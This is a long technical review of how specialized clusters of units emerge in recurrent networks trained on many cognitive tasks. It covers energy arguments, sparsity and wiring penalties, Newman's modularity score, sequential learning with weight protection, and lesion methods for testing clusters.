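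In the Ctx DM tasks, the experimenters draw the strength of the evidence independently for the two modalities, so every combination of extremes occurs. According to the theory, this favors separate units for each modality's evidence, and the main 2019 network did develop one group of units for each. A stronger test would be to retrain the network without the trials in which both modalities give strong evidence, whether for the same stimulus or for different ones, and see whether the groups merge.

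### From variables to tasks

The energy argument is less convincing as an explanation of why units divide up by task. Suppose *x* varies only in task A and *y* only in task B, and each is zero in the other task. The two are never extreme together, so all four corners of the square are missing. If the tasks are equally common and the shifts are fixed, the energy is 2.33 with separate units and 1.33 with mixing at 45 degrees. The rule input could switch off the shift of the idle unit, but that would only lower the energy of separate units to 1.33, the same as with mixing.

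Interference between tasks could favor clusters in networks with non-negative activity. Driscoll and colleagues argue that computations that might disrupt each other have to use orthogonal patterns of activity, meaning patterns whose unit-by-unit products sum to zero. With negative activity, the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal even though both units are active in both. With non-negative activity, the sum can be zero only if every term is zero, so no unit can be active in both patterns. The network could instead vary in orthogonal directions around a shared positive baseline, but that baseline is the inefficient shift from the worked example. Tanh networks, whose activity can be negative, can separate computations along directions that don't line up with single units.

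Neither argument fully explains the main 2019 network, which formed clusters without a penalty on activity. Across the 256 networks, changing that penalty from 0 to 0.001 had little effect on the counts. By contrast, Dorrell and colleagues tested a feedforward network that output two features of an image. Its hidden units separated the features when their activity was non-negative and both activity and weights were penalized, but not without these constraints.

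Ordinary training may already favor small weights and low activity. Whittington and Dorrell appeal to such built-in biases toward simple solutions, though they call them poorly understood. One could check this by recording total activity while training networks with no penalty, and comparing specialized networks with unspecialized ones that perform equally well.

The starting weights are a less likely explanation. Networks that started from a random orthogonal matrix had similar numbers of clusters to those that started from a scaled identity matrix, which might seem to encourage units to specialize because it connects each unit only to itself.

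### Context and the dimension of the input

Whether clusters form also depends on the tasks and inputs. In *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi (2026) trained networks on tasks in which the right response to a stimulus depends on context. Specialized groups of units emerged without any constraint on where units could connect, but only when the input was low-dimensional, meaning that it varied in only a few independent directions.

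A likely reason is that the hidden units have to compute more when the input is low-dimensional. Suppose the correct output is *x* in one context and *y* in the other. If *c* is 1 in the first context and 0 in the second, the output is *cx* + (1 − *c*)*y*. No weighted sum of *x*, *y* and *c* can produce this output, because it contains the products *cx* and *cy*. The hidden units have to compute these products, and a unit that is active in only one context is a simple way to do so. If the input already contains *cx* and *cy*, a weighted sum is enough and the units don't need to specialize.

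Whittington and Dorrell describe a small example of the same trade-off. A ReLU network has to sort four points into two classes. No straight line separates the classes in two of the input's dimensions, but a third dimension does separate them. When the classes are far apart in the third dimension, the network uses it and represents the points with two hidden units. When they are close together, the network uses four, one for each point.

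In the 20 cognitive tasks, the stimulus and the rule arrive on different input units, so the hidden units have to combine them, which should favor specialization. This would be easy to test by adding inputs that already combine the stimulus with the rule. If Johnston and Fusi's result carries over, the clusters should weaken.

Another version of the work, *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, attributes the outcome to the geometry of the representation before training. Networks that started with other geometries learned either no clear structure or specialization only at the level of the population. Networks with modular representations later learned new contexts quickly if these were related to familiar ones, while networks with less structure were faster at learning unrelated contexts.

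Whether clusters form also depends on how much the tasks have in common. In Battista and colleagues' networks, activity during the rule cue occupied largely the same directions in four of the five economic tasks. Activity in the fifth task, which presents its offers in sequence and requires memory, was almost orthogonal to activity in the other four. A network trained on only those four would show little sign of specialization, even with the same units and training method.

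### Penalties that remove connections

In the 2019 comparison, a penalty on absolute weights had little effect on clustering, even though it pushes many weights to zero and might be expected to break a network into parts. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) found a large effect in feedforward networks and a small transformer, but they did not test recurrent networks.

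Their main network had three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units and learned five rules of binary arithmetic, such as *a* + *b* and *ab*. They silenced each weight in turn and measured how much the output changed for each rule. For each rule, they then kept the most important quarter of the weights in each matrix, leaving out any with no effect. Each resulting subnetwork kept much of its accuracy on its own rule but lost accuracy on the others.

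The specialization score is higher when a weight's importance is concentrated on fewer rules. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score at the end of training rose from 0.28 with no penalty to 0.48 at a penalty strength of 1 and 0.88 at a strength of 5. Raising the strength to 10 did not increase the score further. The first layer remained mostly shared across rules. A penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights without removing them, produced larger and less specialized subnetworks.

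Several differences could explain why the 2019 comparison found so little:

- The modules of Shi and colleagues are sets of individual weights. Two modules can use the same hidden unit through different connections, so a specialized set of weights need not show up as a cluster of units.
- Each of their rules has its own block of outputs, which encourages specialization near the output. The 20 cognitive tasks share one output ring.
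- Their network computes all five results at once from the same input, with no rule input to switch between tasks.
- Their weakest nonzero penalty had a coefficient of 1, compared with at most 0.001 in 2019. The two losses differ in scale, but the 2019 penalties may simply have been too weak.

The last possibility is the easiest to test. Researchers could train recurrent networks on the cognitive tasks, strengthening the penalties until performance begins to fall. Penalties on connection length are different because they act on the layout of the wiring.

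### Training one task after another

The networks described so far learned all their tasks together, with trials in random order. Animals usually learn tasks one at a time. When a network learns this way with ordinary training, each new task tends to overwrite what it learned from earlier ones.

The 2019 team reduced this problem by protecting weights that mattered for earlier tasks. While the network learns a new task, its loss includes the extra term

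$$L_{\text{protect}} = c \sum_k \Omega_k \left(\theta_k - \tilde\theta_k\right)^2$$

Here θ<sub>k</sub> is the current value of weight *k*, and the same symbol with a tilde is its value at the end of the previous task. The constant *c* was 1. The importance Ω<sub>k</sub> is large if changes in the weight greatly reduced the loss on earlier tasks, relative to how far the weight moved. Moving a weight by 0.3 adds a penalty of 0.18 if its importance is 2, but only 0.0009 if its importance is 0.01. The network therefore learns new tasks mainly by changing weights that were unimportant for earlier tasks.

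The team trained networks of ReLU units on seven tasks in sequence, with 400,000 trials per task. Go and Dly Go came early, and Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2 came last. The team also had to make the decision tasks easier by increasing the differences in stimulus strength tenfold.

Protection changed how the units divided between the two Ctx DM tasks. In networks without it, the FTV distribution kept its three strong peaks. With protection, most units were near the middle of the distribution, and only small peaks remained at the ends. The order of training cannot explain the difference, because both sets of networks learned the tasks in sequence, with Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2 together in the last stage.

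The earlier tasks probably explain the single main peak. By the last stage, the network has learned DM 1, DM 2 and MultSen DM, in which evidence from either modality can drive the choice. Protection preserves the weights that make this possible, so the network has to build its new solution around units that already respond to both modalities. Networks in which only some of the weights could change also had a single main peak, which suggests that restricting weight changes matters more than the particular method of protection.

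Incomplete learning might also contribute. A network that averages the two modalities would reach about 75% accuracy and have units with FTVs near zero. The team included networks that scored above 80%, but a network could reach that threshold by averaging on four-fifths of trials and selecting the right modality perfectly on the rest. Protection also made the Ctx DM tasks much slower to learn. Plotting the FTV distributions only for networks above a stricter threshold, such as 95%, would show whether the middle peak remains.

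### The comparison with monkeys

The FTV distribution from the monkey recordings has one broad peak, with no strong peaks at the ends. It looks more like the distribution from networks with protected weights than the one from networks with ordinary training. The 2019 team infer that adult brains may not develop the best circuit for a newly learned task, even after months of practice, because they also have to preserve what they already know. They suggest that specialized circuits for computations that many behaviors share could instead arise through evolution and development.

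This hypothesis is reasonable, but the match in shape is weak evidence for it. Noise in the recordings pulls FTVs toward zero, as the added term in the task variance implies. The data also include multi-unit recordings, in which one electrode picks up several neurons. If one of those neurons responds only in the motion task and another only in the color task, the combined signal varies in both tasks, and its FTV can be zero even though both neurons are fully specialized.

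The recordings also come from one area, the frontal eye field, which helps to control eye movements. The monkeys reported their choices with eye movements in both tasks, so the activity of neurons that encode the choice would vary in both. Specialized neurons could be elsewhere in the brain. The network uses one set of units for everything from processing the stimulus to producing the response, and the analysis includes all of them.

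Moreover, several kinds of network have a single peak. Gated tanh networks have one without any sequential training, although theirs is narrower, so the monkeys' data cannot identify protected learning as the cause. A better test would record the same neurons while some animals learn two tasks in sequence and others learn them interleaved from the start. If the hypothesis is right, the interleaved group should have more neurons near the ends of the distribution.

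A broad peak is also compatible with reuse at the population level. Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) report in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* that mice in a delayed matching task reuse the same directions of neural activity for new stimuli and for different kinds of memory. FTV is computed for one neuron at a time, so it could miss this kind of reuse entirely.

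## Whether the clusters are also separate in the wiring

The clustering procedure uses only activity. Two hidden units get similar task-variance profiles if their activity varies in the same tasks, even if they are not connected. A shared input is enough to cause this. In the control by Khona and colleagues, for example, units formed clusters although each connected only to itself.

*Functional Modularity in Mind and Machine* draws the same distinction between architectural modularity, which comes from the connections between neurons, and functional modularity, which shows only in how a subset of neurons behaves. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) argue that functional groups can disappear when the correlations in the inputs change, whereas groups in the recurrent wiring remain available for later tasks.

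### Newman's modularity score

The usual measure of structural modularity is Q, a score that the physicist Mark Newman developed for networks of all kinds. It compares the share of connection weight that lies inside groups with the share one would expect if each unit kept its total weight but spread it at random. For a symmetric matrix without negative entries,

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{ij}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(g_i, g_j)$$

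Here *A<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight between units *i* and *j*, *k<sub>i</sub>* is the sum of unit *i*'s weights, and 2*m* is the sum of the whole matrix. The last factor is 1 if the two units are in the same group and 0 otherwise. Take four units with these weights:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unit 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unit 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
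| Unit 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The matrix sums to 4. If units 1 and 2 form one group and units 3 and 4 the other, the entries inside groups sum to 3.2, or 80% of the weight. Every unit has the same total, so the expected share inside groups is 50%, and Q is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Pairing unit 1 with unit 3 and unit 2 with unit 4 leaves 10% of the weight inside groups, and Q falls to −0.4. Putting all four units in one group gives a Q of 0.

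The highest possible Q for *g* groups of equal size is 1 − 1/*g*. That is 0.5 for two groups and 0.92 for twelve, so scores for different numbers of groups are not comparable.

Recurrent weights can be negative, and the weight from unit 1 to unit 2 usually differs from the weight from unit 2 to unit 1. Researchers typically take absolute values, then either add the two directions together or use a version of Q for directed connections. Taking absolute values makes strong inhibition between two groups count as a strong connection. Suppose two large groups of equal size have weights of +0.2 within each group and −0.3 between them. Only 40% of the absolute weight is within the groups, so Q is about −0.1, even though they may be working as two distinct groups that inhibit each other.

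To test whether task-variance clusters are separate in the wiring, one would compute Q for those clusters and compare it with Q for random groups of the same sizes. Many studies instead use modularity maximization, in which an algorithm searches for the grouping with the highest Q. *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* (2023) divides the units of recurrent networks this way. The search shares a weakness with the silhouette rule, because it can usually find a division with a positive score even in a randomly wired network. It also places each unit in exactly one group, so it cannot represent a unit that works equally with two. The same paper connects this one-group assignment to the idea that neurons have an "all-or-nothing" affiliation with modules.

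### Groups 1, 2 and 12

The 2019 team examined the wiring most closely for Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2, in which the network sees the same stimuli but must judge a different modality in each task. In one example network, they grouped units by the share of their variance that falls in Ctx DM 1 rather than Ctx DM 2, instead of using the k-means clusters. Units with a share above 0.9 make up group 1, those below 0.1 make up group 2, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 make up group 12, which takes part in both tasks.

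The team then compared the average weights onto, between and out of these groups:

| From | To | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Modality 1 inputs | Group 1 | Strong and tuned to direction |
| Modality 1 inputs | Group 2 | No strong tuning |
| Inputs of both modalities | Group 12 | Tuned to direction |
| Rule input for Ctx DM 2 | Group 1 | Strongly negative |
| Rule input for Ctx DM 1 | Group 2 | Strongly negative |
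| Groups 1 and 2 | Themselves | Positive |
| Groups 1 and 2 | Each other | Strongly negative |
| Groups 1 and 2 | Group 12 | Positive |
| All three groups | Output ring | Tuned to direction |

These weights suggest how the network solves the task. In the earlier Ctx DM 1 trial, modality 1 favors the stimulus at 60 degrees and modality 2 favors the one at 200 degrees. The rule input for Ctx DM 1 suppresses group 2. Group 1 units that prefer 60 degrees receive slightly more input than those that prefer 200 degrees. Group 1 excites itself, which helps maintain and amplify this difference, and it inhibits group 2 further. It also excites group 12, which receives the selected evidence and drives the response.

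The team silenced units by setting all their outgoing weights to zero. When group 1 was silenced, the network could no longer perform Ctx DM 1, but it performed the other tasks as well as before. Silencing group 2 likewise disrupted only Ctx DM 2. Silencing group 12 impaired all five tasks in the decision-making family, including DM 1 and DM 2, in which only one modality is present.

The direct inputs to group 12 probably explain why the network can perform DM 1 without group 1, since evidence from modality 1 can still reach group 12. In Ctx DM 1, however, these inputs also carry evidence from the irrelevant modality, and none of the listed average weights blocks it. Group 1 presumably outweighs this evidence by adding an amplified version of the relevant evidence. One could check this by removing only the direct inputs to group 12 and retesting the network.

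#### Evidence beyond the profiles

This dissection is much stronger evidence for specialized groups than clustering alone. A profile shows only that a unit's activity varies in Ctx DM 1 and not in Ctx DM 2. The rule weights show that the Ctx DM 2 rule input inhibits group 1, which explains the difference. The outgoing weights show that group 1's response to the stimulus has an effect downstream. The lesions confirm that the network needs the group for the task in which it is active. These three kinds of evidence come from separate measurements, and any of them could have contradicted the others.

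The groups are still not separate in Newman's sense. Groups 1 and 2 have strong negative weights onto each other, and both feed group 12. If Q were computed from absolute weights, all of these connections would lower it. The three groups look more like specialized parts of one circuit than like separate circuits that share a hidden layer.

The dissection also comes from a single example and omits the units that fall between the cutoffs. Those units might connect the groups in ways that the simple circuit lacks.

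#### Different weights inside one cluster

Units in the same cluster can have quite different weights, because task variance doesn't depend on which direction a unit prefers. One unit in group 1 may receive its strongest input from 90 degrees and another from 270 degrees.

This affects how one should average the recurrent weights. Suppose that within a group, units with similar preferences excite each other with a weight of +0.3, and units with opposite preferences inhibit each other with a weight of −0.3. Averaged over all pairs, these weights could cancel, and the group would seem to have no internal connections. The 2019 team therefore included only pairs whose preferred input directions were within 30 degrees of each other, which is one pair in six if preferences are spread evenly around the circle. The reported pattern of excitation and inhibition describes those pairs, and the rest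 may follow a different pattern.

The same tuning could make the results of a search for high Q misleading. If units connect most strongly to others with similar preferences, the best-scoring groups might each consist of units that prefer one range of directions, drawn from every task cluster. The groups would then match the task clusters poorly even though the wiring is organized, mainly by direction.

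### Penalizing long connections

Liu and colleagues tested whether a cost on wiring would bring functional and spatial groups together. They placed 400 hidden units on a 20 × 20 grid and trained the network on the 20 cognitive tasks with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\left(\sum_k |w_k| + A\sum_{ij} d_{ij}\,|W_{ij}|\right)$$

The first sum covers all weights and biases, and the second covers only the connections between hidden units. The distance *d* is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between two units, divided by 20. In the main example, λ was 0.00001 and *A* was 1. Before multiplying by λ, a weight of 0.5 adds 0.525 to the penalty if it connects neighbors and 1.45 if it connects opposite corners of the grid.

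The training method, brain-inspired modular training, also swaps the positions of two units when this lowers the penalty on long connections. Each unit keeps its connections, so swapping doesn't change what the network computes. Swapping helps because a network that already performs well would otherwise tend to keep its long connections.

After training, only about 100 of the 400 units were still active, and they lay near the middle of the grid. Liu and colleagues clustered them by normalized task variance and found that units in the same cluster tended to be close together. The weights mostly shrank with distance, apart from a second peak at a distance of about 0.6, or 12 grid steps. The team attributes that peak to connections between modules. (Their printed formula divides the steps by 400 instead of 20, but no distance could then exceed 0.1, so it is probably a misprint.)

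Two scores measured how the clusters were arranged on the grid. One was the share of isolated units, those with no member of their own cluster among their eight neighbors, and the other was the average size of the clusters on the grid. Both were compared with the scores from 10,000 random rearrangements of the active units. Networks with the distance penalty scored well below the rearranged versions, so their clusters were more compact than expected by chance. Networks with an ordinary penalty on absolute weights, or with no penalty, scored within the random range.

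The result for the comparison networks was almost inevitable because, as the team notes, a unit's position has no effect on the loss without the distance term. Even if a network's weights were perfectly modular, its modules would still be scattered across the grid. The comparison therefore shows that the distance penalty organizes the layout, but it provides little evidence about whether ordinary networks have modules in their weights. Testing that would require a score that ignores position, such as Q.

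The study does show that functional clusters can coincide with mostly local wiring with little loss of performance. On the 20 tasks, the networks with the distance penalty had a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than those with the ordinary penalty. Self-connections alone are enough to solve these tasks, so Liu and colleagues also used the 84 harder tasks, which require interaction between units. With the units arranged along a line, the clusters were again more compact than expected by chance, and the trade-off was about as good as with the ordinary penalty.

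### Modular wiring without specialized groups

Béna and Goodman (2024), in *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, worked in the opposite direction. They built modular wiring into a network and tested whether its parts took on different functions. Each network had two groups of recurrent units. Every unit connected to all others in its own group, and a fraction *p* of the possible connections joined the groups. For this design,

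$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

In the main experiment, each group had 25 units and received an image of its own handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether the digits were both odd or both even. This arrangement should favor specialization, because each group needs to recognize only its own digit and send the other group a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

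Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways:

- They trained a separate classifier to identify each digit from one group's output.
- They silenced one group and measured how much worse a shared classifier became at identifying each digit.
- They held one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar a group's activity remained.

Each measure gives a group one score per digit, rescaled so that 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If each group scores 0.9 for its own digit and 0.7 for the other, the difference for each group is 0.2, and the specialization of the whole network is also 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

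By all three measures, specialization was weak even when Q was above 0.4, and it rose sharply only as Q came very close to its maximum of 0.5. The formula helps to explain why, since a Q of 0.4 corresponds to a *p* of 1/9, which leaves about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction. That is far more than the groups need to exchange one bit, and enough for them to share almost everything they compute. With a single connection in each direction, Q is 0.498.

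Specialization also depended on conditions that Q does not measure. It was stronger when the groups were small, when few connections joined them, and when each received only its own digit. It was weaker when the two digits were correlated, since each digit then carried information about the other. In networks with many connections between groups, specialization also dropped during a trial, as soon as the groups began to exchange signals. A measure averaged over the whole trial, as task variance usually is, would hide this change.

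These networks are small and the task is artificial, so the exact values of Q will not carry over to the 20 cognitive tasks. But one counterexample is enough to show that modular wiring does not guarantee specialized function. The network with only self-connections had functional clusters without any wiring between units, so functional clusters do not guarantee clusters in the wiring either.

### Scoring activity and weights in the same network

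Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, computed Q separately for each network's activity and wiring. The activity matrix contained the absolute correlation between each pair of units. The wiring matrix contained the sum of the absolute recurrent weights in both directions between each pair.

In one task, the network had to remember two bits, each of which brief pulses could switch on or off. The preprint, *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, lists 40 hidden units and 1,000 training iterations for this task. In the other, a gated network received the sum of two chaotic signals and had to separate them. The team divided the hidden units into two fixed halves before training and penalized the mutual information between them, which is the amount that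 the activity of one half reveals about the activity of the other. Averaged over 20 runs, the scores were:

| Task | Training | Q of activity | Q of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit memory | With information penalty | 0.299 | 0.114 |
| Two-bit memory | Without it | −0.016 | Not given |
| Signal separation | With information penalty and penalty on squared weights | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| Signal separation | With information penalty only | 0.380 | 0.013 |
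| Signal separation | Without information penalty | Not given | −0.005 |

For 40 units in two equal halves, a uniform matrix scores −0.013, because it has no entries linking a unit to itself. The score of −0.016 therefore means there is no modular structure. If the two halves have similar total weights, a score of 0.114 means the average weight inside a half is about 1.7 times the average weight between halves. For activity, a score of 0.299 means correlations inside a half are about four times as strong as those between halves.

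The memory networks used tanh units. Without the information penalty, most units responded to both bits, and the networks performed about as well as with it. Tanh units can therefore form specialized groups under enough training pressure, though they seldom do so otherwise.

In 10 of the 20 memory runs, Q for the weights stayed below 0.1. Tomoda and colleagues treat these as cases of functional specialization without matching structure, but their example fits this description poorly. One half of the network handled both bits almost alone, while the other half's activity was mostly noise. This satisfies the information penalty, since noise carries no information about the working half, but the two halves did not divide the task between them.

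The signal separation task provides better evidence. Removing the penalty on squared weights lowered Q for the weights from 0.088 to 0.013, while Q for activity hardly changed. So two networks can have almost equally modular activity but very different values of Q for their wiring.

A likely reason is that training starts from random weights, many of which never become useful. If these leftover weights have an average absolute value of 0.3 everywhere, and training adds 0.2 inside each half, Q is about 0.125. If a penalty shrinks the leftover weights to 0.1, Q rises to 0.25, though the useful wiring is the same. A low Q in an unpenalized network, such as the main 2019 network, might therefore reflect leftover weights rather than a lack of modules.

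Tomoda and colleagues also found that Q for activity rose within the first 300 training steps of the memory task, while Q for the weights rose more gradually. They conclude that functional specialization comes first and probably drives the change in structure. The order could instead be due to a difference in how sensitive the two scores are. Activity depends on the weights, so some weights must have changed before the correlations in activity did, and a small change in weights can change those correlations a lot.

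### The number of tasks and the size of the network

None of these experiments tests whether learning many tasks makes the wiring more modular. Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, trained networks on different numbers of the 20 cognitive tasks. They used hidden layers of 64, 32, 25 and 16 units, ran each setting five times, and measured Q on the absolute values of the recurrent weights, keeping each connection's direction.

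With 64 or 32 units, Q did not appear to depend on the number of tasks. With 25 or 16 units, it rose with the number of tasks, and at 16 units the networks trained on only three tasks clearly scored lowest. Wu and Gu conclude that networks develop modules when they have to fit many tasks into few units. However, the smaller networks also performed worse, so the effect appeared mainly where networks had difficulty learning the tasks. The main 2019 network had 256 units, four times as many as the largest network here. If the trend continues, training on 20 tasks would do little to make its wiring modular.

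Wu and Gu also compared networks that gained connections during training with networks that had 800 connections from the start. The growing networks began with 84 unconnected hidden units and gained 10 connections every 500 batches until they also had 800, about 11% of the possible connections. Over ten runs per setting, the growing networks ended with higher Q, whether the connections were random, favored short distances, or combined the two rules.

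*Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* also examines the order of training. Networks that learned several tasks together were more modular than those that learned one, especially when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity. Networks that learned tasks incrementally were the most modular, and they lost less performance when the experimenters removed selected connections.

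The result for incremental learning contrasts with the 2019 result, in which networks that learned tasks in sequence with protected weights had less specialized units than networks trained in the ordinary way. The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different training methods and measured different things. Learning tasks one after another may make the wiring more modular while making single units less specific to a task. Computing Q and the FTV distribution on the same networks would test this.

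## Removing clusters to see which tasks fail

To test whether a task depends on a particular cluster, researchers usually lesion the cluster, which means silencing its units and running the tasks again. They can't tell this from task variances and connection weights alone, because both describe a network that is working normally. The word "lesion" comes from the study of brain damage. In a simulated network, researchers can lesion any set of units, leave everything else untouched and undo the damage afterward.

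### The procedure

The 2019 team lesioned every cluster in turn:

1. Measure the intact network's performance on each task.
2. Set all the weights from one cluster's units to the hidden and output units to zero.
3. Rerun every task, with no further training.
4. Subtract the intact performance from the new performance.
5. Restore the weights and move on to the next cluster.

This has the same effect on the rest of the network as holding the cluster's activities at zero. With 12 clusters and 20 tasks, the result is a table of 240 changes in performance.

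Some of these changes will be noise. If the true accuracy is 95% and each measurement uses 200 trials, the standard error of a change is about 2.2 percentage points. Even if no lesion had any effect, roughly 11 of the 240 entries would be more than two standard errors from zero. Using the same trials before and after the lesion reduces the noise.

The same failure can also look worse in one task than in another. If a lesion leaves the network unable to respond, it holds fixation on every trial. Its accuracy is then zero in Go but 50% in DMS, where half of the trials require no response. Because any response within 36 degrees of the target counts as correct, a lesion that raises the typical error from 5 to 25 degrees might not reduce accuracy. Reporting the size and type of errors alongside accuracy would help with both problems.

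### The 2019 clusters

In the 2019 network, cluster 3 was specialized for the three Anti tasks, which matches the result of lesioning the Anti units in the preprint. Clusters 5 and 6 were specialized for decision-making tasks in modality 1 and modality 2. Lesions of groups 1 and 2 separated Ctx DM 1 from Ctx DM 2 even more sharply.

Cluster 8 took part in both decision-making and delayed decision-making tasks. The 2019 team concluded that decision making and working memory have "a common neural substrate". In the text, they describe this cluster by its selectivity but give no numbers for how much removing it impaired performance.

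Removing a cluster removes all of its roles at once, so even if removing cluster 8 ruined both families equally, the cluster might do something different in each. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility for attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. When two tasks share a head, it may respond to different facts in each, and its output may affect later parts of the model differently.

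### Removing a cluster and keeping only that cluster

A lesion tests whether a cluster is necessary for a task. Testing whether it is sufficient requires silencing everything else. Pugavko, Maslennikov and Nekorkin (2023) ran both tests in *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks*. Their 256 hidden units were spiking neurons, which send brief pulses instead of continuous activity. The network learned 12 tasks, two versions each of six types.

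The two tests have four possible outcomes:

| | The task works with only this cluster | The task fails with only this cluster |
|---|---|---|
| **The task fails without this cluster** | Necessary and sufficient | Necessary, but depends on other clusters |
| **The task works without this cluster** | Sufficient, but others can replace it | Neither necessary nor sufficient |

Some tasks depended mostly on one or a few clusters. For example, cluster 13 was especially important for the first version of the delayed go task. But for the first version of the plain go task, removing any of several clusters did similar damage. Removing cluster 1 did the most damage in almost every task, and that cluster also performed satisfactorily on its own compared with the others.

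Pugavko and colleagues infer that cluster 1 contains the neurons with the most mixed selectivity, meaning they respond in many different conditions. But a large cluster would produce the same result, and they report no cluster sizes in the text. Size is a plausible explanation because the largest group in their hierarchical tree consisted of weakly active neurons with no strong preference between tasks. They also contradict themselves about cluster 1, naming it as a main contributor to the second version of the reaction-time task and then calling that task the exception to its dominance.

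Pugavko and colleagues grouped neurons by average firing rate instead of task variance, so their clusters differ from those in the 2019 version. A neuron that fires steadily throughout a task, whatever the stimulus, counts as taking part. The clusters are therefore better at capturing constant drive but worse at showing which neurons carry information about the stimulus.

Testing a cluster alone is more informative when it succeeds than when it fails. If the cluster can perform a task alone, its units and their connections to the inputs and outputs must be enough for that task. A cluster that fails may only be missing the background excitation or inhibition it normally gets from the others, and replacing that background with a constant input might make it work again.

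### Shared and specialized clusters in economic choice

Battista and colleagues trained 20 networks on all five economic tasks, then lesioned clusters in one representative network by holding each cluster's activity at zero for the whole trial. They had clustered excitatory and inhibitory units separately, which gave three excitatory clusters and two inhibitory ones.

Silencing the cluster specialized for the sequential task impaired that task and left the others largely intact. Silencing the cluster for the ternary task, in which the network chooses among three goods, selectively impaired the ternary task. Silencing the shared cluster severely impaired all five tasks. These results fit the clusters' profiles well, but the team does not describe a comparison with silencing random groups of units of the same size. That comparison matters most for the shared cluster.

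They measured how many trials the network completed and how often it chose the best offer on those trials, which separates a network that can't hold fixation from one that makes poor choices. Accuracy can still look too high if a lesioned network fails to complete mainly the hard trials, since the remaining ones would be easier. The percentage drop in accuracy also depends on the number of options. A fall from 95% to chance is a relative drop of 47% with two options and 65% with three.

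Another of their lesions shows that failure doesn't always mean that information is missing. When they removed every recurrent connection, the network lost the competition between options and could no longer choose, but its hidden units still carried the values of the offers.

### Random groups of the same size

Removing 60 units will usually do more damage than removing 6, whatever the units do. To find out whether a cluster matters more than its size would suggest, one can lesion many random groups with the same number of units:

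1. For a cluster of *n* units, draw 1,000 random groups of *n* active units.
2. Lesion each group and rerun every task.
3. For each group, subtract the average damage in the cluster's weak tasks from the average damage in its strong tasks.
4. Count how many random groups have a difference at least as large as the cluster's.

The subtraction matters because claims about specialization concern which tasks fail, and total damage is weak evidence of that. Matching the groups by total activity or outgoing weight would also help, since a random group may include many units that barely influence anything.

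Random groups are a fairly lenient comparison because removing them spreads the damage across the network. Removing 20 of 200 active units at random takes only about two units from a cluster of 20, and the other 18 may compensate. A stricter control would remove all 20 units from a different cluster.

Cluster sizes can help with interpretation. In *Fronto-parietal networks shape human conscious report through attention gain and reorienting*, for example, Liu, Bayle and colleagues (2023) trained a smaller network of 50 units to detect faint targets on the left or right. A cue appeared before each target, on the same or opposite side. They clustered the units by how their activity changed over time, then lesioned the clusters.

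Removing a cluster of 20 units reduced the share of targets that the network detected. Removing a cluster of only 8 units did the same and also made the network worse at discriminating between targets, so cluster size can't explain the difference. Removing a third cluster, of 11 units, impaired performance only when the cue had been on the wrong side. Performance returned to normal when the targets were very strong, so a lesion can appear harmless because the test is too easy.

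### Zeroing units or replacing them with their mean

Zeroing a unit removes everything it sends, including any constant activity. For unit *i* in task *A*, the mean squared change at the unit is

$$\big\langle r_i(j,t)^2 \big\rangle_{j,t} = \mathrm{TV}_i(A) + \Big\langle \big\langle r_i(j,t) \big\rangle_j^{\,2} \Big\rangle_t$$

The second term is the constant drive, which task variance leaves out. Suppose a unit's activity is 0.4 for half the stimuli and 0.6 for the rest. Its task variance is 0.01, but its squared mean is 0.25, so constant drive accounts for 96% of the change.

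Losing this drive could make the network fail a task even if the cluster carries no information about the stimulus in that task, just as losing units whose activity never changes could. Softplus networks are especially prone to this problem because their units are never completely silent.

The alternative is to replace each unit's activity with its average. If the average is taken across stimuli at each time point of the same task, only the first term of the equation remains, and the mean squared change equals the task variance. This makes mean replacement the closest causal counterpart to a task-variance profile. Part of the result is also automatic, because in a noise-free run, mean replacement can't affect a task in which the cluster has zero task variance. The cluster's activity already equals its average. Only zeroing can show whether the task needs that constant activity.

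The choice of average matters too:

| Replacement | What it removes | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The cluster's entire output | Nothing |
| Average at each time point within the task | Differences between stimuli | Rule signals, timing and constant drive |
| Average over all tasks and times | Differences between stimuli, tasks and times | Average drive |
| Activity from another trial of the same task | The link to the current stimulus | Rule signals and a natural pattern of activity |

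Researchers who study language models have compared these options in most detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component, so it repeats its main experiments with averages. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favors averages and activity from other inputs, because both keep a model closer to its usual range. Both also remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs, so what the lesion tests depends on which inputs are chosen.

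Replacing each unit's activity with its mean can still produce an unnatural pattern. Suppose eight units represent eight directions, and each is at 0.8 for its own direction and at 0 for the others. The mean for every unit is 0.1, so the replacement makes all eight weakly active at once, which no stimulus does. Using activity from another trial avoids this, but it sends the rest of the network a clear signal for the wrong direction, which can disrupt the task more than setting the units to zero.

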